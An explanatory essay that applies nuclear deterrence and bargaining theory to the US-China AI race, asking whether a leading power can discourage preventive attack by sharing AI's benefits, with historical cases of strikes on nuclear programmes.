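# Nuclear deterrence and the AI race: can a leading power keep the peace by sharing the benefits?

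## Nuclear deterrence, strategic stability and the AI race

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on it throughout the Cold War, and today's nuclear-armed states still do. The AI race is a competition, mainly between the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence and use it to gain economic and military strength.

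If one state, the leader, pulls far ahead in AI, its strongest rival, the second-place state, may conclude that in a few years it will be unable to resist the leader's demands, and may consider attacking while an attack could still change something. One proposed remedy is for the leader to share what AI produces, whether money, services, computing power or the technology itself, so that the rival has less reason to risk an attack. In the first two decades after Hiroshima, nuclear strategists developed most of the vocabulary needed to judge this proposal.

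### Denial and punishment

Deterrence keeps an opponent from acting by making it expect that the action will fail or bring it more harm than gain. Deterrence by denial lowers the attacker's chance of success, with interceptors, decoys, thicker concrete or a second factory somewhere else. Deterrence by punishment leaves the target open and relies on the threat of retaliation. A city with no missile defence may still be safe if its government can destroy the attacker's cities in reply.

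Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, applies both ideas to AI in a chapter of the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. The defender mostly pays for denial up front, whether or not anyone attacks, and an AI industry has many weak points to protect. Punishment costs less in advance, but the opponent has to believe the threat. Covert sabotage is hard to deter this way, because a government cannot retaliate against an attacker it cannot identify. Mueller also notes that denial works only if attacking costs something. A state that can launch a cyberattack for almost nothing has little reason not to try, even if it is very unlikely to succeed.

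### What the bomb changed

In 1946 the American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the military had so far existed to win wars, but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point quotes this passage alongside present-day discussion of AI. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the fullest account of why in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, to which Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, traces the modern study of threats.

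In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the book's opening chapter, Schelling argues that humanity could already kill on an enormous scale before the bomb, contrary to the popular view. Against defenceless people, he wrote, nuclear weapons can do little "that cannot be done with an ice pick". Japan was defenceless by August 1945, and the United States could probably have exterminated its population with bombing, blockade and disease, given enough time and the will to continue.

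Nuclear missiles let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. In the First World War, the German army could not reach French civilians until it broke through the Allied lines, and the Allies could not do decisive harm to Germany until they had beaten its army. Hitler's V-2 rockets did fly over the British forces, but they carried only conventional explosive, too little to force a surrender. Schelling called military victory in such wars "the price of admission" because whoever won on the battlefield could then threaten the loser's population, while the loser could not threaten the winner's. With nuclear missiles, a country whose army is collapsing can still destroy the cities of the country that is beating it, so victory becomes "no assurance against being terribly hurt".

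This is why a small arsenal can protect a weak state. If the state can destroy a few of an attacker's cities, its territory is unlikely to be worth the loss, even to an attacker with far stronger conventional forces. In the same RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea, arguing that even a magnificent defence industry gives a country no great ability to take over or coerce such a state. He expects the same to hold for a nuclear-armed state that has fallen behind in AI, even against an attacker with swarms of AI-controlled drones. The protection is most reliable when vital interests are at stake, because nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a lesser issue such as fishing rights.

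To deter an enemy, a state must also keep some of its power to hurt in reserve. In June 1962 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed that even in a nuclear war the United States should aim at the enemy's forces and spare its cities, to give the enemy a strong reason to spare American ones. Schelling thought this sensible and utterly unlike conventional war, because the threat to the cities worked only while they were still standing. An opponent with nothing left to lose cannot be deterred, which matters for the AI race because a state in second place might come to believe that it was about to lose everything anyway.

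### Secure retaliation and the two halves of stability

None of this follows from owning nuclear weapons alone. Schelling illustrates the problem with two gunfighters in a Western town. Each can kill the other, but only the slower one dies. If a surprise attack can destroy the opponent's weapons on the ground, whoever strikes first has the advantage. Deterrence therefore depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a surprise attack.

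When both sides have that ability, they are mutually vulnerable, because each can destroy the other no matter who strikes first. The idea that this could deter both sides is older than nuclear weapons. Schelling quotes Winston Churchill telling the House of Commons in November 1934 that if two powers could do each other equal and hideous damage by some method of war, with no advantage to either, probably neither would use it. Churchill admitted that he could not prove this.

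Strategists call the result strategic stability, and it has two parts. One is that neither side gains by striking first. From 1960 the United States kept submarines armed with nuclear missiles on patrol. A Soviet surprise attack might have wrecked American airfields and missile silos, but the submarines would have survived to retaliate, so Moscow had little to gain from striking first and Washington had less reason to launch in haste on an uncertain warning. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) treat the survival of such submarines as central to strategic stability, and ask what would happen if AI made research on undersea detection ten times faster, so that a decade brought a century's worth of progress. Experts disagree about whether any amount of progress in detection could make a whole nuclear force vulnerable.

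The other part of strategic stability is that neither side gains by building without limit. Missile defence was the hard case in the Cold War. If one country built interceptors, the other would add missiles until it was again sure that enough would get through, and both would have spent a great deal to end up where they began. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites. This was always the weaker part of stability, and both countries went on adding warheads to their missiles for years after the treaty.

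### Superintelligence and decisive advantage

The fear behind the AI race is that superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, could end mutual vulnerability or make it irrelevant. Strategists have to reason about such a system even though nobody can describe in advance what it would be able to do. Fearon complains, fairly, that "vastly exceeds human capabilities" is therefore "more of a placeholder than a definition".

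A state might hope to gain a decisive advantage from AI, meaning a lead so large that it could impose its will on every rival, including nuclear-armed ones, and keep that position. Mueller's list of the capabilities enthusiasts have in mind includes weapons and cyberattacks that no other state could defend against, defences able to stop a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's political system. The weapons, cyberattacks and defences would directly affect the nuclear balance. Economic growth would work more slowly, by letting the leader outspend everyone else on everything.

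A small lead might grow into a large one if AI takes over the work of improving AI, because better systems would speed up the research that produces still better systems. Pruet and colleagues cite two widely read essays, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, that explore how even a small initial lead could become decisive. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the RAND collection, expected AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and faster-than-human AI to contribute materially to the pace of innovation. Fearon doubts that any such lead would result in conquest, because he thinks the second-place state can lose the race badly and still be too dangerous to invade.

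### Where the race stands in late 2026

The United States leads China in AI by several months. According to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index of capability, American developers built every frontier model from 2023 to early 2026. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to fourteen months. A seven-month gap means that a Chinese model scores about as well as the best American model did seven months earlier.

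Government testers get similar figures. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of about six months. CAISI estimated a gap of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it had tested in April. A comparison by Epoch AI covering the first months of 2026 gives a gap of only four months for the best open-weight models. GLM-5.2 probably led that class when it was released.

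Cyberattack skills have drawn the most attention because they are the ability closest to a weapon. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. In November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party said that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer held in critical areas, especially cybersecurity. Its main evidence was an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.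 That five-month gap is only one or two months shorter than Epoch AI's estimate, a smaller difference than the report's language suggests, and the committees were arguing for countermeasures.

A single percentage is a poor guide to the gap between American and Chinese models because it depends heavily on the test. In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent and Mythos Preview 93 on a set of graduate-level science questions, nearly all of which leading models now get right. On a private test of rewriting software in a different programming language, they scored 42 and 80. The gap is also clear on the hardest cyber tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave Kimi K3, a July release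 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 41 known browser flaws to exploit. The model never gained full control of the target program, while the most capable American models did so in 20 cases on average.

The American lead may last or shrink. In favor of its lasting, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined. But Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) counts three American companies at the frontier against dozens of strong Chinese ones. The House committees add that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities, which is a cheap way to stay close behind.

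At the present pace of AI research, a lead of four to eight months is far from a decisive advantage. But if AI made that research ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace.

### The motive to attack early

A state that expects to be in a weaker position later has a reason to fight now. An attack made for that reason is preventive, while a pre-emptive attack answers a strike believed to be imminent. In Schelling's Western town, a gunfighter who sees the other man's hand move and draws first is pre-empting, while one who shoots a neighbour for taking shooting lessons is acting preventively. Secure retaliatory forces greatly reduce the incentive for pre-emption, but they do less to discourage preventive attacks, which are driven by fear of the rival's future strength.

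Mueller regards preventive attack as the path to war most closely tied to the AI race. An attacker might target data centres, chip factories, power lines, the models themselves or the people who build them, using anything from missiles to covert sabotage. The decision to attack would depend on what leaders believe about a rival's progress, and they have little evidence to go on. In 1949, paper filters carried by aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet atomic test, but the Modern War Institute essay recalls that some senior officials in Washington still would not accept that their monopoly was over. No comparable method will detect the first superintelligence, so a second-place state could attack out of fear of a breakthrough that was years away or had not worked.

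China might equally well do nothing. Mueller warns against assuming that its leaders want to stop American progress by force. They may prefer to let American companies do the expensive early work, then steal or copy the results and put them to use faster. That looks like a reasonable plan while China is a few months behind, but it would look worse if the gap began to widen and Beijing could no longer see how to close it.

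The leader's familiar options are to protect its AI industry or threaten retaliation. Under a more recent proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter one another's bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Besides denial and punishment, Mueller describes an approach he calls "reassure and reward", which makes the existing situation attractive enough that attacking it seems a bad choice. He mentions transparency and technology-sharing agreements. Brundage suggests giving states early access to the commercial benefits of AI as a reward for keeping to agreed safety and security standards.

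Defences and threats lower what the second-place state can expect from an attack, while shared benefits are meant to raise what it can expect from waiting. Peace holds only if the state expects to do better by waiting. But it would then be giving up its chance to act now in return for later benefits from a leader that might by then be strong enough to stop sharing them. The central question is whether any form of sharing can overcome this problem.

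## When a second-place state is better off waiting than attacking

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them, so it is puzzling that governments ever choose it. Fearon based his theory of why states fight on this puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), three decades before he wrote about AI. The theory also helps show what a promise of shared benefits would have to achieve to stop a second-place state from attacking.

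### Why some deal always beats a war

Fearon imagines two players dividing $100. They can agree on a split and keep it, or they can fight. A fight costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100, so on average it is worth $30 to each. Neither should accept less than $30, but any split that gives each player more than that leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon calls this set of splits the bargaining range. It exists because fighting is costly, and it widens as the costs rise.

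States of unequal strength have a bargaining range too. Suppose one side would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two sides c₁ and c₂, measured as shares of the stakes. Both then prefer to war any settlement that gives the first side a share between p − c₁ and p + c₂. Such a settlement can leave the weaker side with little or nothing. If one player in the $100 example has a 90 percent chance of winning, a fight is worth $70 to that player and minus $10 to the other, who would do better to accept nothing than to fight. A second-place state in AI fears ending up in that position.

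Fearon doubts that many disputes leave states with nothing to divide, because states can pay each other or trade concessions on other matters. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Only one state can be dominant, but it could pay the others in a similar way by sharing the benefits of AI. If AI makes the leader very rich, the leader could pay more, and a war would waste more.

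### Secrets and bluffs

Rational governments may still fight if they disagree about who would win. When both players in the example feel certain of victory, each thinks a fight is worth $80, and no split of $100 can give them both that much. They could settle the disagreement by showing each other what they have, but a government that admits to weakness gets a worse deal, so every government has a reason to bluff. Fearon proves that, in a simple version of the bargaining, statements that don't themselves affect either side's payoff don't change the risk of war.

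States have plenty of room to bluff about their AI capabilities. Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellite images show much about a rival's weapons and the size of its data centres, but little about its algorithms. Spies in the rival's leading project would help. A rival's capabilities are even harder to judge when developers keep their strongest systems to themselves, as happened with Mythos Preview.

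In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that this uncertainty is the main danger. She worries about a long period in which each government has to guess how close the other is, and suggests that a faster, more transparent race might be safer because everyone would sooner have the same understanding of where each side stands.

However, better information does not always calm a rival. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that the British government became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. A second-place state that saw clearly into the leader's laboratories might likewise learn that its worst fears were correct.

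### Promises that the stronger side will not keep

Powell found that even when states have no secrets from each other, a commitment problem can still lead to war if power shifts far enough and fast enough. The state that is gaining strength cannot commit itself to being generous later, so both sides may see a deal they would prefer to war and still be unable to rely on it.

This example of Powell's model uses invented numbers. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of everything the two states are dividing, and the second-place state has an even chance of winning today. If it fights now, it can expect to get 40 percent of the original total on average, half of the 80 percent that survives. But the leader's chance of winning is about to rise from 50 to 90 percent. The leader could then expect 72 percent from fighting and would not settle for less, so the second-place state could keep at most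 28 percent. It therefore does better by attacking now.

If the leader's chance of winning were going to rise only to 70 percent, the leader could demand 56 percent, and the second-place state might keep 44. The second-place state would then have reason to wait, since war now is worth only 40 percent to each state. The break-even point is a jump of 25 percentage points, as long as both states care mainly about the long run. With the larger jump, both would gain more than from fighting now if the leader could commit to leaving its rival 45 percent permanently. But once the leader is stronger, it has no reason to keep that promise.

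The speed of the shift matters because the leader can also compensate its rival with what it controls today. If power shifts slowly, a generous concession each year can make up for the rival's small loss that year, but no single year's concession is large enough to make up for a sudden jump. This complicates Kreps's proposal, because a faster race would shorten the period of guesswork but could also produce a jump that leads a state to attack even without miscalculating.

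Fearon also argues that a declining state may fear the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it does not expect an invasion. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia could have promised not to, but Fearon thinks such a deal would have been "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". He claims that this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself.

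In ordinary diplomacy, states often keep promises because they will need each other's cooperation again. Fearon shows why this breaks down between two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. A gunslinger who trusts the other and gets shot cannot punish the betrayal. A decisive advantage in AI could have the same effect, because the rival would be unable to punish a leader that broke its word.

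A rising state can give others less reason to attack by handing over some of its new strength or limiting it. European powers once called this "compensation". When one state gained territory, it was expected to let others make gains too. But the state giving up strength then faces its own commitment problem. Finland refused to cede a few small islands to Stalin in 1939 partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and a war followed.

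Powell finds that such concessions need not lead to war if each one changes the balance of power only slightly. War can result when a single concession changes it by a large amount, which in the example above would again have to be more than 25 points. A leading power therefore has some reason to share militarily useful technology in small steps.

### The condition for peace

Five quantities determine what the second-place state can expect from waiting:

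- q is the chance, as the second-place state sees it, that the leader will gain a decisive advantage.
- h is the chance, again as the second-place state sees it, that a leader with such an advantage would keep its promises.
- N is what the second-place state gets if no decisive advantage arises.
- S is what it gets if the advantage arises and the leader shares as promised.
- D is what it gets if the advantage arises and the leader breaks its promises.

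Let A be the value of attacking now, after subtracting the costs of the attack and of any retaliation. The second-place state prefers to wait, or is at least indifferent, when

**(1 − q)N + q[hS + (1 − h)D] ≥ A**

Nobody can measure these quantities, so the values here are only illustrative: N is 100, S is 120, D is 0 and A is 70. An attack would be worth 70 if, for example, the state had an 80 percent chance of ending up with 100 and a 20 percent chance of ending up with nothing, and lost 10 in either case by attacking.

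If the second-place state puts the chance (q) that the leader gains a decisive advantage at only 0.2, waiting is worth at least 80, even if the leader is certain to cheat. Attacking is worth 70, so the state is better off waiting even with no trust in the leader, as long as q is below 0.3. At q = 0.5, the possibility that no advantage arises contributes 50, and the promise of sharing has to add the other 20. For that, the state must see at least a one-in-three chance that the leader will keep its word. At q = 0.9, the required chance is 0.56.

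| Case | q | Lowest h at which the state waits |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.2 | 0 |
| Starting values | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Starting values | 0.9 | 0.56 |
| Shared benefits doubled (S = 240) | 0.9 | 0.28 |
| Better outcome if betrayed (D = 60) | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Stronger attack option (A = 85) | 0.9 | 0.69 |

At q = 0.9, doubling the shared benefits, S, halves the trust required, while raising D from 0 to 60 cuts it by four fifths. To get the same reduction by raising S alone, the leader would have to offer 600, five times the original amount. S matters only if the leader keeps its promises, whereas D is what the second-place state gets if the leader breaks them. If D were 70 or more, this state would never attack, even if it were certain that the leader would win the race and then cheat. A surviving nuclear arsenal might keep D that high.

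If h is zero, S drops out of the calculation and no offer helps, however large. Even a state that sees a one-in-twenty chance of the leader keeping its word would need an S of more than 1,300 at q = 0.9. Superintelligence might produce enough wealth to match that figure in dollars, but S measures how much the second-place government values the outcome. It is hard to imagine a government valuing any amount of money at thirteen times its present independence and security.

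The last row of the table shows how sharing can backfire. If the leader hands over computing power or models that make sabotage easier, A might rise from 70 to 85, and the second-place state would need more trust before it would wait. The same technology might also help that state defend itself later, which would raise D. In this example, raising D from 0 to 37.5 would cancel the effect of the higher A. So whether sharing technology makes peace more likely depends on how much it helps the recipient attack now compared with how much it helps the recipient resist later.

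### What moves the numbers

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines what could tempt governments into preventive attacks over AI. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) lists the four variables from RAND's edition of that work: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well different preventive measures would work, what those measures would cost, and whether leaders see conflict with the rival as inevitable. The expected shift mostly affects q and D, while the effectiveness and cost of an attack determine A. A government that thinks conflict is inevitable has in effect set h close to zero.

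A state that is behind has less reason to attack if new AI systems take years to spread through a country's economy and armed forces, because it can expect to catch up, and q stays low. According to RAND, the danger is greatest when leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages, rapid change and a lasting reward for being first.

This depends on what leaders believe. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that China will follow American AI closely, and that American security is probably not good enough to prevent it. If so, Chinese beliefs about American AI should stay fairly accurate. But the paper also notes that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. That scepticism keeps q low for now, but it could vanish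 quickly after a dramatic demonstration. A government whose estimate of q jumped from 0.2 to 0.9 in a few months would need a great deal of trust that nobody had spent time building.

Mueller's suggestion that China may prefer to follow and copy corresponds to a high value of N in the condition. Measures against copying, which the American congressional committees want to strengthen, would therefore make waiting less attractive to China. If they worked so well that N fell from 100 to 80, the second-place state in the example would need some trust in the leader once q passed 0.125, rather than 0.3. Stopping the copying might still be worthwhile despite this drawback.

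Waiting also has running costs, because a state that relies on its nuclear arsenal may have to keep paying for more submarines, decoys and warning systems as the leader's technology improves. Powell shows that a government may choose war even if deterrence would work, because deterring an attack for ever is too expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower feared that the endless cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A second-place state with a slower-growing economy would feel this pressure more strongly, and each extra cost would lower N.

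The value chosen for A may be the least realistic part of the example. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher's essay, contends that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the rival's progress would probably be too poor to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to start one. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, which would lower A further. If A were 10 or less, the state in the example would wait even at q = 0.9 and with no trust.

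An open attack on a nuclear-armed leader could easily be worth less than that, because the attacker might lose its own cities. Covert sabotage would be far less risky, but it might delay the leader by only a few months, and the second-place state would then face the same choice against a more alert rival. An attack would be worth as much as 70 only if it did lasting damage and provoked little retaliation. No such option is obviously available today, although a panicked government could persuade itself that one was.

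The condition also treats each state as a single decision-maker. Powell describes a case in which war is bad for the country but good for the faction in power, because winning would help it stay there. Shared benefits such as cheap medicines and rising incomes might be excellent for Chinese citizens and still leave the Communist Party afraid of losing its hold on the country. The decision to attack depends on what the people who would order it expect to gain or lose, so a leader designing an offer has to consider what those people would get from it.

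### How likely such a war is

Delaney applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and ends up more worried than before. Delaney thinks a country that develops superintelligence alone will more likely than not gain a decisive advantage. By definition, no outside power could then hold it to earlier treaties. Delaney accepts that other countries would much prefer a share of the wealth to risking nuclear war, if they could believe the promise to share it. In the terms used above, S is high and q is above 0.5, but h is too low for the offer to work.

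Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*, using the assumptions behind the case for racing. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both are true, rivals have a strong reason to stop the winner by force.

Katzke and Futerman nevertheless describe the race as a trust dilemma, which leaves more hope than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, while in a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back if it were confident that the other would too. Fearon thinks two states should be able to resolve a trust dilemma by talking. Whether the AI race is one depends on the leader. If the leading government would keep racing even after its rival had stopped,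 it is in a prisoner's dilemma, which talking will not resolve.

Two readers of Delaney's essay thought it much too gloomy. One, who had spent some time on the question, put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 percent, arguing that undermining a whole nuclear force is extremely hard, drone swarms have possible counters, and AI would struggle to outdo the best human hackers. The last argument now looks the weakest, because the strongest American models are good at exploiting browser flaws, but the argument about nuclear forces does not depend on it. The other reader expected rivals to experience superintelligence mainly as a useful commercial product, with military uses developing gradually, much as they did for computers.

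This disagreement matters a great deal for benefit sharing because, with the illustrative numbers, trust in the leader becomes necessary once q passes 0.3. A government that accepted the first reader's estimate could wait without trusting the leader, but one that accepted Delaney's would first need to be convinced that the leader was telling the truth.

Researchers at RAND are less worried about war. Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025), by Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues, covers a wider range of causes. RAND's summary of the article lists preventive war alongside new opportunities for aggression, wars that are less damaging to the attacker, governments using foreign conflict to distract an unhappy public, accidents involving AI weapons, and bad or hawkish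 advice from AI systems. The researchers expect familiar restraints to hold, since leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight catch some mistakes.

Those restraints are good reasons for optimism about the present race, in which the second-place state is only a few months behind and has a working nuclear deterrent. They are less reassuring in the case that worries Delaney, where one country is visibly pulling away and its rival believes its own deterrent is about to fail. The two forecasts can therefore be reconciled, since war may be unlikely in most years but much more likely in a short period when a government decides that q has become very high.

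Burdette and Demelash think a preventive attack is more likely to be launched to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent one. A country that already had such a system would know what it was worth, and might also have better weapons for stopping others from getting it. The attacker would then be the leader, which complicates any plan to keep the peace by buying off the second-place state. Sharing money would do little to reduce the leader's temptation to attack, and sharing technology could increase it by helping the rival catch up.

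## What past attacks on nuclear programmes show

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from August 1945 until August 1949. It could have attacked the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly, but did not. Burdette and Demelash worry about this kind of attack in the case of AI. Governments have since planned many strikes on other countries' nuclear programmes and carried out some of them. These cases help us estimate A, the value of an attack to the attacker, more realistically.

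### The American monopoly

The historian Gentile describes the idea of preventive war as widespread in the United States after 1945, although leaders who supported it were often cryptic because striking first went against a powerful American ideal. The philosopher Bertrand Russell was more open. Many commentators have accused him of wanting to use war to force the Soviet Union into a world government. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, finds that Russell did publicly support a form of preventive war in those years, and for a time denied having done so.

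The most notorious calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said the country should consider a war of aggression for the sake of peace. The air force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, who had said he was ready to attack as soon as he got the order. President Truman then quieted official discussion of the subject, according to Time's *Background For War*, but ordinary Americans kept talking about it.

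The United States also had practical reasons for holding back. It had only about a dozen atomic bombs in 1947. Its planners expected Soviet tanks to roll across Western Europe and saw atomic bombing as the only way to offset them. *The Early War Plans*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes one such plan, code-named Pincher, which needed forward air bases that were not yet available and assumed that a blockade and a gradual build-up of American forces would follow. An attack would therefore have started a long war in which America's allies suffered first, so the Soviet Union could punish an American attack even before it had an atomic bomb.

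The Soviet Union was the second-place state in these years, and it didn't attack either. Stalin put enormous resources into building a bomb, and spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs supplied the American plutonium design, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied. Stalin also kept a large army in central Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948, but he didn't go to war.

Waiting was an easy choice for Moscow in terms of the condition for peace. A few dozen bombs did not give Washington a decisive advantage, the Soviet Union had good reason to think it could catch up, and it could not bomb the plants in Tennessee and Washington State that produced the material for American bombs. Mueller's guess that China would rather follow and copy than attack fits this history well. But if AI begins to speed up AI research, copying a four-year-old system may no longer be enough to catch up.

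### Two powers consider attacking China

By the early 1960s, both superpowers had nuclear weapons and China was trying to build them. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to reconstruct how close the United States came to attacking China's nuclear facilities. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought a Chinese test would probably be the worst event of the decade. Another official remembered Kennedy musing that "an anonymous airplane" might take out the facilities. The administration tried to interest the Soviet Union in joint action and, when Moscow refused, explored a commando raid from Taiwan.

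Robert Johnson, a State Department official, did the first careful analysis. In 1963 Johnson concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because American forces could hit China while China could not hit the United States. China would probably use its weapons to deter attacks and would stay cautious. The following year Johnson examined four ways of destroying the programme:

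- An American air raid would need too many flights to destroy the targets completely.
- Taiwan did not have the aircraft for a raid of its own, and the United States could not convincingly hide its help.
- Sabotage by agents inside China was impractical because there were no such agents.
- A team of 100 Taiwanese commandos, dropped by parachute, could do great damage but could not completely destroy a facility.

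Robert Johnson thought that even a successful attack would only "buy some time", perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia. In September 1964, a month before the Chinese test, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided it was better to let the test happen than to launch an unprovoked attack, and the president agreed. Burr and Richelson think the coming election and his wish to avoid a wider war in Vietnam also played a part.

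The test showed that even a perfectly executed raid might have missed the source of the bomb. American analysts had assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they suspected that a reactor at Baotou was making it. Robert Johnson thought commandos could conceivably destroy that site. But the bomb used enriched uranium, which a plant at Lanzhou had been producing since January. The analysts had thought that plant was behind schedule.

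Burr and Richelson conclude that attacking China's nuclear programme would have done far more harm than good, because China did not become more aggressive once it had the bomb. George Rathjens, an official at the time, thought Robert Johnson was too relaxed about a Chinese bomb. He argued that losing two or three major cities would devastate the United States far more than China, and that destroying the Chinese programme would discourage other countries from starting their own. India's 1974 nuclear test gives some support to his argument about other countries.

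The Soviet Union had changed its mind about China by 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting along the border. In August, Moscow threatened action against China's nuclear forces, though historians do not know whether it meant to carry out the threat. China had tested a hydrogen bomb two years earlier, and a Soviet attack risked nuclear retaliation and a huge land war. Beijing agreed to border talks in September but kept its weapons and continued building more.

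### Strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. The Israeli government feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Iraq was in no position to hit back, because it was fighting Iran and had no border with Israel. The UN Security Council condemned the raid but imposed no sanctions.

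The raid destroyed the reactor, but Saddam Hussein's government then turned to enriching uranium in secret, with far more people and money than before. International inspectors discovered the scale of the effort only after the Gulf War of 1991. Scholars still disagree about whether the raid helped. *Attacking the Atom*, by Kreps and Fuhrmann, cites works on the subject including Richard Betts's *The Osirak Fallacy* and an article by Dan Reiter whose title puts "success" in quotation marks.

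Israel's attack on Syria in September 2007 worked better. Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building in the eastern desert with North Korean help. Israel kept quiet about the raid, partly so that President Assad could hold back without embarrassment, and he did not retaliate. Syria cleared the site and is not known to have tried again. Unlike Iraq, it had little money or expertise of its own and depended heavily on a foreign supplier. It also fell into civil war four years later.

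Iran had a larger and more dispersed programme than either. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed it in a 12-day campaign, arguing that Iran was getting too close to being able to build a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had found no credible sign of a coordinated weapons programme (Murphy 2026, *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*). But Iran did have 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

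The attackers destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's enrichment plants then known to be operating. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American air base in Qatar, and the fighting soon stopped. American officials said the strikes had set the programme back by about two years, but a leaked assessment from the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months.

The bombing also left the attackers knowing much less about the programme. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), 17 months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites.

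In February 2026, eight months after the first campaign, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Their wider aims now included overthrowing the government, and the opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran's retaliation was far more damaging than in 2025. It fired on American allies across the Gulf and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which caused the largest disruption to oil supplies on record. Iran's government had much less reason for restraint when its survival was at stake, though an attacker that suffers little retaliation once may expect the same again.

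By early December the war had neither ended nor settled the nuclear question. In October, Vice President Vance was still demanding a "meaningful" cut in Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) reported that by mid-November President Trump had said no nuclear deal was needed, while Iranian officials rejected proposals to send the enriched uranium abroad. According to Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, Iran has also raised the prospect of enriching to 90 percent, roughly weapons grade.

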